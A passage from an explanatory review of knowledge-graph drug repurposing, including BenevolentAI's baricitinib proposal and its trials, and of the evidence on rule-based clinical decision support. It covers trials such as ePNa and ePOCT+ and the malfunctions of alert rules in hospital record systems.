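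Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged whether 16 of TxGNN's predictions were correct. Their judgments were right 79% of the time when they saw TxGNN's explanations and 54% when they didn't. But 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so a person who agreed with all of them would have scored 75%. The explanations may have helped people spot mistakes, or just made them more inclined to agree.

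### Why good test scores can mislead

Researchers usually test such a model by hiding some known treatments at random and checking whether it ranks them above other drug–disease pairs. TxGNN scored 0.913 out of 1 on one such test, and the best older method scored 0.873. These scores overstate the performance of all the models, because information about the hidden answers can remain elsewhere in the graph, a problem called *leakage*. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model that has learned that a common type of antidepressant treats depression can easily predict that it also treats obsessive–compulsive disorder.

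They therefore ran harder tests. In one, they hid every treatment for the diseases under test. The older methods did much worse, and TxGNN scored 19% higher than the best of them. In another, they hid treatments for a whole group of related diseases and removed some of the biological links. TxGNN still led, though by only 0.5% in one of the nine groups.

Leakage can be subtler. Himmelstein and colleagues checked whether their model could have predicted that bupropion, an antidepressant, helps people stop smoking. The model ranked it ninth for nicotine dependence, even though their list of treatments did not include that use. But regulators had approved bupropion for that use in 1997, twenty years earlier, and the approval may have led researchers to study its effects on nicotine receptors more closely. A graph from before 1997 might not have had the links that supported the prediction.

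Popular nodes distort tests as well as searches. Well-studied drugs have more links and more known uses, so a model can score well by predicting that a popular drug treats a popular disease. To account for this, Himmelstein and colleagues shuffled the graph's links while keeping each node's number of links the same, and counted only the improvement over the shuffled version. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* uses the same principle to find connections between any two nodes that exceed what their popularity would predict. By contrast, *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia*, from November 2026, adds points for a drug's frequency and its central position in the network, which favours drugs that are already heavily studied.

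The training data also lacks true negatives, because databases record that a drug treats a disease far more often than they record failed attempts. Hetionet's 29,044 "non-treatments" are mostly drug-disease pairs for which nobody has listed a use, and a few may be treatments the model is supposed to discover.

Hetionet's model had a 97.4% chance of ranking a real treatment already in Hetionet above another randomly chosen drug-disease pair. This fell to 85.5% for additional uses from another database and to 70.0% for uses under study in clinical trials. Random ranking would give 50%. The clinical trial set is an imperfect test because many drugs in trials turn out not to work.

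A time-split test is stricter because researchers freeze the graph at a certain date and have the model predict treatments that regulators approved later. This removes anything people learned because of the approval, though the literature may already have mentioned drugs that were close to approval. Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN on ten later approvals, and it ranked two of them in the top 5% of drugs for the disease. Random ranking would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The top 5% also contains nearly 400 drugs, far more than anyone could test for one disease.

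### 136 million pairs

Even a very accurate model produces an enormous number of wrong leads at this scale. TxGNN's drugs and diseases form

$$7{,}957 \times 17{,}080 \approx 136 \text{ million pairs.}$$

Nearly all of these are useless. If a model wrongly accepted 0.1% of them, it would produce about 136,000 false leads, or eight for every disease.

PrimeKG lists 9,388 known drug uses. Suppose, generously, that 10,000 more remain undiscovered and that the model finds 80% of them. Its list of 144,000 leads would then contain 8,000 good ones, or about one in 18. But in a test with equal numbers of true and false pairs, about 99.9% of the pairs the same model accepted would be true.

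Developers can reduce this problem by looking only at the few highest-scoring drugs for each disease. Past prescriptions offer another easy filter. Huang and colleagues examined the records of 1.27 million patients at Mount Sinai in New York and found that doctors more often prescribed patients the drugs that TxGNN ranked highest for their disease than those it ranked low. But a patient may take a drug for a second illness that often accompanies the first, so a prescription does not prove that the drug treats the disease.

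### Baricitinib

BenevolentAI, the company behind the COVID-19 proposal, had built its graph to find targets for new drugs. It drew the data from dozens of databases and from software that extracts information from scientific papers. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), written entirely by BenevolentAI staff, describes what happened.

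In January 2020 the graph contained very little about the new virus, so the team ran the software over recent papers on coronaviruses and added about 40,000 links. A query returned 556 human proteins associated with the virus, and an algorithm grouped them by how they interact. The team narrowed the list with a literature search for proteins involved in viral entry. They noticed a small cluster that included AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from their surface (endocytosis), and suspected that the virus used this process to get into cells. Over two more rounds they added proteins involved in endocytosis and in inflammation, the immune overreaction that makes severe COVID-19 dangerous.

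The final query had three nodes:

```
one of 31 endocytosis proteins
        ^
        | acts on
  APPROVED DRUG = ?
        | acts on
        v
one of 75 proteins in inflammatory signalling
```

It returned 16 drugs. The team chose among them using ordinary pharmacology, mainly by considering whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug into the blood. The table shows the team's figures for three of the drugs, converted into nanomoles per litre. The second column is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the AAK1 in a test tube. Drugs tend to be less potent in living cells, so the third column multiplies that concentration by the loss of potency the team estimated from each drug's main target.

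| Drug | Needed in a test tube | Estimated need in cells | Free drug in the blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 11 | 11–55 | 8 |
| Baricitinib | 13 | 26–66 | 68 |
| Fedratinib | 35 | 1,000–3,500 | 170 |

Sunitinib, a cancer drug, bound AAK1 most strongly, but its level in the blood was too low to inhibit its targets, especially the inflammatory proteins. Baricitinib just about reached the level needed to inhibit AAK1, and it was already used to treat inflammation. Smith and colleagues call their estimate of potency "not very accurate". The search took 48 hours, and the team published its suggestion of baricitinib in February 2020.

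Three large randomised trials followed:

| Trial | Patients | Baricitinib added to | Deaths within 28 days, with and without baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | remdesivir, an antiviral drug | 5.1% and 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | usual care | 8.1% and 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | usual care | 12.4% and 13.6% |

ACTT-2 mainly measured recovery. According to *SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation*, patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of 7 days instead of 8, and in 10 days instead of 18 if they had needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. The US regulator authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, partly because of this trial.

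The COV-BARRIER trial gave a clearer result on deaths. In it, 62 of 764 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 100 of 761 on placebo, a reduction of 38%. About 79% of the patients were also taking steroids, which reduce inflammation too.

RECOVERY, a British trial with more than three times as many patients as the other two combined, found a smaller benefit. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022), in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report that baricitinib lowered the death rate by 13%, or roughly one death fewer per 100 patients. Nearly all of these patients were also on steroids, an effective treatment, so the trial mainly measured the benefit of adding baricitinib to steroids. When Abani and colleagues combined nine trials of baricitinib and related drugs, with nearly 12,000 patients, they found that the drugs lowered the death rate by 20%.

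Smaller reviews are less consistent. Manoharan and Lee (2022) pooled four trials in *Baricitinib for the Management of SARS-CoV-2-Infected Patients* and found 26% fewer deaths, while *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib for the treatment of hospitalized adults* found no clear difference after 14 days. The second review covered only 3,010 patients, so RECOVERY deserves more weight.

### How much credit does the graph deserve?

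Baricitinib works against COVID-19, and BenevolentAI proposed it before almost anyone had given it to a COVID-19 patient. Smith and colleagues attribute the first small studies partly to their prediction. Without that prediction, doctors might have tried baricitinib later or chosen a different drug.

However, the claim that needed a graph, that baricitinib would keep the virus out of cells, has the least support. Doctors already knew that the drug reduces inflammation, and the trials did not test the new claim separately. Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug, blocks some of the same inflammatory proteins. It was not among the 16 drugs that the query returned, yet it reduced the combined risk of death and respiratory failure in a Brazilian trial with 289 patients. This suggests that baricitinib's effect on inflammation may account for most or all of its benefit.

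In another trial, ACTT-4, all patients received remdesivir with either baricitinib or the steroid dexamethasone. The organisers stopped it early because it was unlikely to show a difference. Smith and colleagues speculate that remdesivir had made baricitinib's antiviral effect redundant. A simpler explanation is that baricitinib and dexamethasone reduce inflammation about equally well.

People also made most of the important decisions. They chose endocytosis as a target, added inflammation, required one drug that affected both, and rejected sunitinib. The graph let them check these ideas against millions of facts in two days, which was valuable at the start of a pandemic.

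Successes like this also attract more attention than failures. Smith and colleagues mention another group whose knowledge graph produced 41 candidate drugs for COVID-19. Steroids helped and hydroxychloroquine generally did not, but Smith and colleagues knew of no randomised trials of the rest.

### BenevolentAI and Every Cure

BenevolentAI had a worse record in its main business, designing new drugs. It had used its platform to choose the targets for BEN-2293, a skin treatment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema. In April 2023 the company announced that in a trial with 91 patients, the treatment was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo. The company cut about half its staff within weeks. In March 2025 it left the Amsterdam stock exchange and merged into a private company, Osaka Holdings.

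Most new drugs fail at this stage, so one failure is weak evidence against the graph, just as baricitinib is weak evidence for it. BEN-2293 also faced a harder test than baricitinib, whose developers had already shown that it was reasonably safe and reduced inflammation in people, whereas a new drug for a new target has no such record.

Every Cure, an American non-profit, works only on existing drugs. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a physician, has Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. He chose to take sirolimus, a transplant drug, after studying his blood samples, without using a knowledge graph. He has been in remission on it since 2014. Every Cure now uses a graph and machine learning to score about 4,000 drugs against some 18,000 diseases. In 2024 a US government agency awarded it $48 million for the work.

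In early 2025 Fajgenbaum and colleagues described a man with Castleman disease who was close to entering a hospice after other treatments had failed. Their model had ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, as the best candidate. Laboratory tests pointed to the protein that adalimumab blocks, and the patient went into a remission that had lasted almost two years. This case is more convincing than a high score alone because the laboratory evidence and the patient's recovery both support the prediction. But it involves one patient and no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many similar patients would respond. Doctors are also less likely to publish cases in which a predicted drug did nothing.

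Every Cure also promotes injections of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, around breast tumours just before surgery. This treatment has much stronger support, from a randomised trial of about 1,600 women in India. Five years later, 90.1% of the women who had the injection were alive, compared with 86.4% of the others. The surgeons began the trial more than a decade before Every Cure existed, so the result is not a discovery by Every Cure's graph. Every Cure is trying to get a promising treatment into use, which may help patients just as much as a new discovery would.

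### Adam, the robot scientist

The clearest case of a program that made discoveries by explicit reasoning is Adam, a robot that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built and used to study yeast. Adam formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and interpreted the results. The group reported the findings in 2009.

Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes, which carry out known reactions in yeast but whose genes nobody had identified. It had a logical model of yeast metabolism, with statements about which genes produce which enzymes and which substances each reaction uses and makes. To find a candidate gene, it looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched for similar genes in yeast.

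Adam could then test the model's prediction that, if a certain gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should grow differently on particular nutrients. Adam selected the yeast strains and nutrients, grew the cultures and measured their growth over several days. By contrast, a drug-repurposing graph usually produces only a score, and testing the prediction in patients can take years.

Adam's experiments supported 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. It identified three genes for an enzyme that helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, and the researchers confirmed these by hand with purified proteins. They also found strong evidence in older papers for six of the 12 supported hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as having no known gene because its database was incomplete.

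## Does rule-based decision support improve care?

Rules in a hospital's record system are meant to get patients the care that guidelines already recommend, which is a more modest purpose than that of a drug-repurposing graph. Researchers judge the rules by *process* measures, which record what clinicians did (such as whether a patient on metformin had the yearly kidney test), and *outcome* measures, which record what happened to the patient (such as lactic acidosis or death). Decision support often improves process a little, but the evidence that it improves outcomes is much weaker.

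### Six more patients in every hundred

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined usable data from 122 controlled trials of on-screen advice inside a record system that clinicians already used. Most of the trials were randomised, and together they included 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians.

On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received it, so an increase of that size would bring the share to about 45%. When Kwan and colleagues counted only the best result from each trial, the gain was 8.5 points, which would still leave more than half of patients without the recommended care.

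The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination, 6.8 for ordering tests and 7.1 for documentation. Documentation improved most, but better documentation probably has the least direct benefit for patients.

Thirty of the trials also reported yes-or-no clinical endpoints, such as controlled blood pressure, bleeding or death. The median improvement in these endpoints was 0.3 percentage points, or three patients in a thousand. The middle half of the results ranged from −0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, so in at least a quarter of these trials, patients treated with decision support did slightly worse.

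A gap of this size between process and outcome is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that 5.8 more patients in every 100 get a drug, and that the drug prevents a heart attack in one of every 20 people who take it (an invented figure, and a generous one):

$$0.058 \times 0.05 = 0.0029$$

That is about three heart attacks prevented per thousand patients, even though the advice was sound and the extra prescriptions all went to people who could benefit. Few trials could detect such a small effect. A trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 9.7%, and more if it randomised whole clinics, as most of these trials did.

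The median of 0.3 is therefore compatible with a small real benefit. But many of the endpoints were targets for blood pressure or cholesterol, which should respond fairly soon if treatment has changed. In trials that reported blood pressure itself, the median changes were negligible, with a fall of 1 mm Hg in diastolic pressure and a rise of 1 mm Hg in systolic pressure.

Whether reaching six more patients per hundred is worthwhile depends on the type of care. For vaccination it may well be, because the benefit is well established and the population is large. When the recommended step is only presumed to improve the patient's health, Kwan and colleagues doubt that a small gain justifies another interruption for clinicians who are already interrupted too often.

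The trials' results also varied widely around the average. The most successful quarter had gains of between 10 and 62 points. I², the estimated share of the variation between trials that is not due to chance, was 76%. Statisticians usually advise against averaging results that differ this much. Kwan and colleagues did so partly to make the point that over a hundred trials give little guidance on when decision support works, and they call achieving a worthwhile improvement "largely a case of trial and error".

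Older reviews found similar results. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) summarises six earlier reviews by the same group. The systems improved the process of care in 52–64% of trials, but improved patients' health in only 15–31% of the trials that measured it. Systems tested after 2000 did no better than earlier ones.

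### Which of these systems are rule-based?

Kwan and colleagues define decision support to include everything from drug allergy pop-ups to tools with statistical prediction formulas, and they do not separate rules from learned models. Most of the systems presumably ran on rules, since the trials date from before September 2019 and tested whether physicians followed a recommendation, but the 5.8 points do not measure rule-based software alone. Kwan and colleagues expect machine learning to face the same limit, because a better prediction still has to reach a clinician through an alert.

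Hatton, Quarton and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, are more explicit. They reviewed 15 hospital studies of software that advises on antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism. Most of the systems followed guidelines that people had programmed in, and four studies tested "algorithmic" systems, which use machine learning or other statistical models. Their pooled results were:

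| Measure | Odds ratio with decision support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription follows the guideline | 1.75 | 1.26 to 2.43 |
| Antibiotic covers the organism later found | 1.26 | 0.97 to 1.63 |
| Death | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.01 |

An odds ratio of 1.75 would raise guideline-consistent prescribing from 50% to about 64%. But all four studies behind this figure were non-randomised, as were most of those behind the figure for deaths. Hospitals that introduce such software often change other things at the same time, and deaths from pneumonia were falling anyway. In British hospitals, the share of patients with community-acquired pneumonia who died fell from 20.2% in 2009 to 10.4% in 2019. A before-and-after comparison can easily include part of that decline in the software's apparent effect.

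The best trials in this review tested a combination of rules and learning. The two INSPIRE trials included 59 American hospitals, 96,451 patients with pneumonia and 127,403 with urinary infections. When a physician was about to order a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, the software used a decision tree derived from past patients' data to estimate the patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection. If the risk was low, a rule triggered a prompt suggesting a narrower drug. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections.

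These trials are large and randomised, so the change in prescribing is real. It can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the hospitals in the pneumonia trial also received monthly coaching and feedback reports, as ACP JournalWise points out. Length of stay and admissions to intensive care did not differ, which is reassuring when physicians withhold stronger drugs.

A newer review of medication errors is harder to interpret. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 trials, removed the three whose results differed most, and found 15% fewer errors in the remaining nine. Harm from drugs fell by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to a 10% increase. The interventions include insulin calculators, a barcode system for dispensing drugs and an online course for physicians, so the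 average does not describe any one kind of software.

The latest reviews of AI in medicine mostly leave out rule-based systems. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 randomised trials, excluded systems with fixed rules. Forty of the trials favoured AI. Results were mixed among the 15 that tested prediction or decision support, and depended on how well the software fitted into clinicians' work, which was also a problem in the trials of rule-based systems.

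### ePNa and deaths from pneumonia

Studies of a few systems have reported much larger benefits. One of these systems, ePNa, advises emergency departments on patients with pneumonia. It collects data from the health record and recommends tests, antibiotics and a place of treatment (home, ward or intensive care).

ePNa combines guideline rules with prediction models. One formula estimates the patient's risk of dying within 30 days from age, confusion, breathing rate, blood pressure and a blood test. Another score estimates the risk of drug-resistant bacteria. Rules then turn the estimates into advice, so that a predicted risk of death of 5% or more, for instance, counts in favour of admission. Reviewers disagree about what to call this. Hatton and colleagues do not count ePNa among their algorithmic systems, while Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based clinical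 decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, who exclude pure guideline engines, include it as a hybrid.

Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, introduced it at 16 community hospitals belonging to Intermountain Healthcare, a non-profit system based in Utah. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups of hospitals start using a system one after another until all of them have it. Ideally chance decides the order. Here the organisers chose it, giving priority to hospitals that had served as controls in an earlier study. The trial compared 4,536 patients before the change with 2,312 after it:

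| | Before ePNa | After ePNa |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics consistent with the guideline | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 159 minutes | 151 minutes |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 29.2% | 46.9% |
| Sent to intensive care | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Died within 30 days | 8.6% | 4.8% |

The odds of death were 38% lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The reduction appeared in all six groups of hospitals, and an earlier non-randomised study of ePNa had also found fewer deaths.

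However, the patients treated after the change were younger, with a median age of 63 instead of 68, and fewer had heart or kidney disease. A model based on the patients' characteristics predicted that these differences alone would lower mortality by 1.4 percentage points. That leaves 2.4 of the 3.8 points, or 24 deaths per thousand patients, unexplained.

Could ePNa have prevented that many? Guideline-consistent prescribing rose by 6.7 patients per hundred. If better antibiotics accounted for the whole effect, the change of drug would have had to save more than a third of the patients who received it (2.4 ÷ 6.7 = 36%). Few changes of antibiotic do anything like that. Hatton and colleagues also think the changes in prescribing too small to explain the result, and suspect that differences between the two groups of patients account for some or all of it. ePNa may have saved lives in other ways,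 for example through better decisions about where to treat people. But clinicians used it for only 67% of eligible patients, and for 36% in the smaller rural hospitals, so its effect on those patients would have to be larger still. (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, suggest low use as one reason why such systems often disappoint.)

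The change in where patients were treated is easier to believe. Many more went home, and the share of them who needed a hospital bed within a week did not rise significantly (5.2% before and 6.1% after). ePNa's advice also seems to have sorted patients well by risk. Among patients who met its criteria for going home, 0.46% died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of patients who went home although the criteria called for a hospital ward. This does not prove that admission would have saved the latter group, and in a sample of 52 of them, 20 had refused admission.

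### ePOCT+ in Tanzania and Rwanda

ePOCT+ is a tablet program for health workers who treat sick children, and it is closer to a purely rule-based system. Programs of this kind, as Tan (2024) explains in a doctoral thesis on ePOCT+, follow clinical guidelines through a whole consultation. The health worker enters symptoms, signs and test results, and the program proposes a diagnosis and treatment.

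Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) tested ePOCT+ in a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole facilities by chance instead of individual patients (*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*). Twenty Tanzanian health facilities used ePOCT+ and twenty gave their usual care, with about 44,000 consultations over 11 months. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with the tool and 70.1% without it, according to Scimex's *Could consulting an algorithm help doctors prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics?*. The difference is about 47 prescriptions per hundred consultations, roughly ten times the average improvement in prescribing that Kwan and colleagues found. Treatment failed no more often with the tool, according to ContagionLive (2024).

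The facilities with ePOCT+ also received a blood test for inflammation, a haemoglobin test, a device that measures oxygen in the blood, and mentoring for staff. The trial shows that the whole package works, but not how much of the effect came from the rules. A rule to withhold antibiotics when the inflammation test result is low is useless without the test, so it may not be possible to fully separate the effect of the rules from that of the tests.

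In a smaller companion study, observers watched 225 consultations with children under five in each group. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a 2026 review, reports that health workers with ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics to 37.3% of the children, against 76.4% in the other facilities, and that 81.9% of their decisions about antibiotics were appropriate, against 51.4%. The children were younger than in the main trial, which may explain why the prescribing rate with ePOCT+ was well above that trial's 23.2%, but the main trial may also have missed some prescriptions. In both studies, prescribing was lower by at least half with ePOCT+. The observers also found that even with ePOCT+, health workers checked only 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs, against 26% without it.

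*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes a later trial that allocated 32 Rwandan health centres by geography instead of at random. Swiss TPH's *Digital decision support tool reduces antibiotic prescription by more than 60%* (2026) reports that, across nearly 60,000 consultations, antibiotic prescriptions fell by more than 60% and the children recovered no more slowly. Swiss TPH, a tropical health institute, helped develop the tool, but a similar result in a second country makes the Tanzanian one more convincing.

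In both countries, success meant that children did just as well with fewer drugs. The main expected benefit is slower growth of antibiotic resistance. This would help other patients later, and no trial of this length could measure it.

### MIDAS and imaging requests

The MIDAS trial tested decision support for scan requests and had a null result. Such software scores how well a request fits published criteria, so that a physician can reconsider a scan that is unlikely to help. Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), who discuss MIDAS in their review *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, warn that even when scores improve, physicians may order as many scans as before and patients may be no better off.

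Rules are hard to apply to imaging because they depend on why the physician wants the scan, and the record often doesn't contain that reason in usable form. Carriero and colleagues describe an Italian emergency department where reviewers judged a quarter of 2,498 head scan requests to be usually inappropriate. The reviewers could not judge another 410 because the requests gave too little clinical information. A metformin rule, by contrast, needs only a laboratory value. ePOCT+ avoids the problem by collecting the facts during the consultation.

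### What do effective systems have in common?

Kwan and colleagues and Roshanov and colleagues both looked for features associated with success, but they measured success differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kwan and colleagues measured how many more patients received the recommended care. Roshanov and colleagues classed each of 162 trials as a success or a failure, mainly by whether the improvement was statistically significant, so a trivial improvement in a very large trial could count as a success.

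| Feature | Kwan and colleagues: additional gain | Roshanov and colleagues: odds ratio for success |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician must give a reason for refusing the advice | 4.8 points (0.1 to 9.6) | 11.2 (2.0 to 63.7) |
| Clinician can carry out the advice from within the alert | 4.4 points (0.9 to 7.9) | – |
| Children's care | 14.7 points (8.4 to 21.0) | – |
| Few patients received the recommended care to begin with | 3.2 points (0 to 6.4) | – |
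| Patients receive advice as well as clinicians | – | 2.8 (1.1 to 7.2) |
| Advice appears in the record or ordering system | – | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.80) |
| The system's developers ran the trial | – | 4.4 (1.7 to 11.4) |

In both analyses, systems that demand a reason did better, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If half of the systems without this feature succeed, an odds ratio of 11.2 means that 92% of those with it succeed, with a confidence interval from 66% to 98%. In the other analysis, the lower limit of the confidence interval is practically zero.

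The last two rows are discouraging for hospitals. Advice inside the record system did worse than advice delivered in other ways, such as through a separate program, perhaps because it competes with many other alerts. Kwan and colleagues could not make this comparison because every system they included was part of the record system. Systems also did better when their developers tested them, perhaps because developers know how to make them work or are slower to publish failures. ePNa and ePOCT+ were both tested by teams that included their developers.

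None of these associations shows that adding a feature to an existing system would improve it. Hospitals do not choose features at random. They are more likely to demand a reason when a warning is important and well founded, and clinicians are more likely to follow such a warning anyway. A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Say that important warnings improve care by 10 points and minor ones by 2, and that demanding a reason has no effect whatever. If 80% of the systems that demand a reason deal with important warnings, and only 20% of the others do, the average gains are

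$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$$

The difference is 4.8 points, exactly what Kwan and colleagues found, and the feature contributed none of it.

The association between low starting adherence and larger gains is partly arithmetic, because a hospital where 95% of patients already receive the right care cannot gain more than 5 percentage points. Chance also contributes, since a control group that happens to do badly in a trial makes the starting level look low and the gain look large. Many of the trials in children's care took place in large university centres with well-established computer systems, which may matter more than the patients' age. After Kwan and colleagues took children's care and starting adherence into account, the trials' results still varied as much as before.

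A better test is to compare the same system with and without the feature. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, collected 66 trials that made this kind of comparison. Requiring clinicians to respond to the advice made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.1 points in one trial and a median loss of 2 points in three others. These results do not support the feature with the largest odds ratio in the table, but they come from few trials, most of the 66 had a high risk of bias, and clinicians who must respond do not always have to give a reason. Making an alert very hard to override can also cause harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe one such alert that stopped many risky prescriptions but delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the investigators ended the trial early.

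The largest effect in the direct comparisons came from showing advice automatically instead of waiting for clinicians to request it, with a median gain of 22 points in three trials. Roshanov and colleagues had found no significant association for the same feature. Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of their figure as low, but it fits what MYCIN's builders suspected, that busy physicians seldom ask a computer for advice. The content of an alert matters too. Kwan and colleagues point out that a reminder of the approved uses of a strong antibiotic doesn't address the physician's worry that a very sick patient is getting worse. The INSPIRE prompts addressed that worry by informing the physician that the patient was unlikely to have a resistant infection.

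## How do rule-based systems fail, and have they harmed patients?

The people who built a system are often at hand during a trial to keep it working, but in everyday use its rules can stop working without anyone noticing, trigger for the wrong patients, or give good advice that busy clinicians dismiss. A few patients have had treatment delayed or missed as a result, and one large trial raised the possibility of extra deaths. Nobody knows the full extent of the harm, partly because few people look for it. Reports published by April 2022 described 130 malfunctions of rule-based systems, but only 29 of the descriptions covered the possible effect on patients.

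### Four kinds of failure

An alert can fail because of its medical content, the patient's data, the software links it depends on, or the clinician's response.

| What fails | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A rule meant for all heparins, a family of blood thinners, lists only one type | No alert for patients on the other type |
| Patient data | The record contains a penicillin allergy that the patient no longer has | Needless warning |
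| Software links | Another system gives a drug a new code, and the rule still looks for the old one | No alert for patients with the new code |
| Human response | A physician dismisses a correct warning after a long run of irrelevant ones | Correct advice has no effect |

The knowledge in a rule-based system can be wrong from the start or go out of date, as MYCIN's advice on antibiotics did. Often the medical idea behind a rule is sound but a detail is wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a drug list that included forms that don't reach the rest of the body, so a rule about tablets could also trigger for a cream.

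### The amiodarone rule

The best-documented broken link is from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a yearly thyroid test. Its reminder worked roughly like this:

```
IF    the patient has taken drug 40 for at least a year
AND   has had no thyroid test in the past year
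THEN  suggest a thyroid test
```

In November 2009 the record system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule that triggered reminders for patients on the drug. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* why the effect was hard to see. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it later had the new code, but they would not have been due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.

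One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the reminder, which failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. By then it had suppressed an estimated 9,774 reminders, or 29% of the number expected. The same reminder can appear many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was smaller. The researchers do not report whether anyone's thyroid disease went undetected.

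They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time, and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one for the child's sex and the other for whether the child smoked. Neither had a value to match, so both were always false and the rule could never trigger. An estimated 176,708 reminders failed to appear, though again many would have been repeats.

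Two other faults had the opposite effect and produced unwanted alerts. After a software upgrade, the hospital's system generated about 859,000 unwanted reminders, including reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a restart caused a database fault in an outside drug-classification service, which began to report that no drug belonged to the same class as aspirin. A rule that recommends such drugs for heart disease then triggered for patients who were already taking them, producing about 70,000 excess alerts in 19 days.

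### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

Users reported both floods of false alerts almost immediately. The thyroid and lead reminders were missing for years, and nobody reported it. A mammogram reminder for a baby boy is obviously wrong, but when a reminder is missing, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who needs nothing. A physician can notice the fault only by remembering the rule and working out that it should have applied, and a physician who can do that hardly needs the reminder.

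A rule-based system can stop working entirely without users complaining. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital that sent its scan requests to an outside service for advice. A faulty connection blocked the replies for four days. No user complained, although the rule normally triggered more than 1,000 times a day. The hospital found out because an automatic monitor detected that the number of triggers had dropped to zero.

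### How common are malfunctions?

The Brigham team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 11 reported four or more a year. None was totally confident that their safeguards would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The survey shows that malfunctions were not limited to the Brigham, but the 93% is not an estimate for all hospitals, because the survey went to a professional mailing list and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

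The 2018 study went further and classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites. Grouped a little more broadly than in the original, the causes were:

| Cause | Malfunctions |
|---|---|
| Mistake in designing or building the rule | 25 |
| New code or unexpected kind of value | 16 |
| Defect in the record system's software | 10 |
| Moving rules between development, test and live systems | 7 |
| Fault in an outside service | 4 |
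| Other | 6 |

A rule may expect a number for potassium but receive an unexpected value from the laboratory, such as "specimen hemolyzed" (the red cells had burst). One of the "other" cases was a flu vaccination reminder that a staff member had to switch on each autumn. The reminder stayed off in two separate years because that person was on leave.

In 33 of the 68 malfunctions, the rule triggered when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to trigger when it should have. Users found 37 of the malfunctions. As Wright, Ai and colleagues note, users were much more likely to notice false alerts than missing ones, so missing alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest. Just over half of the rules had been faulty since they went live.

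### Wrong drug codes in veterans' records

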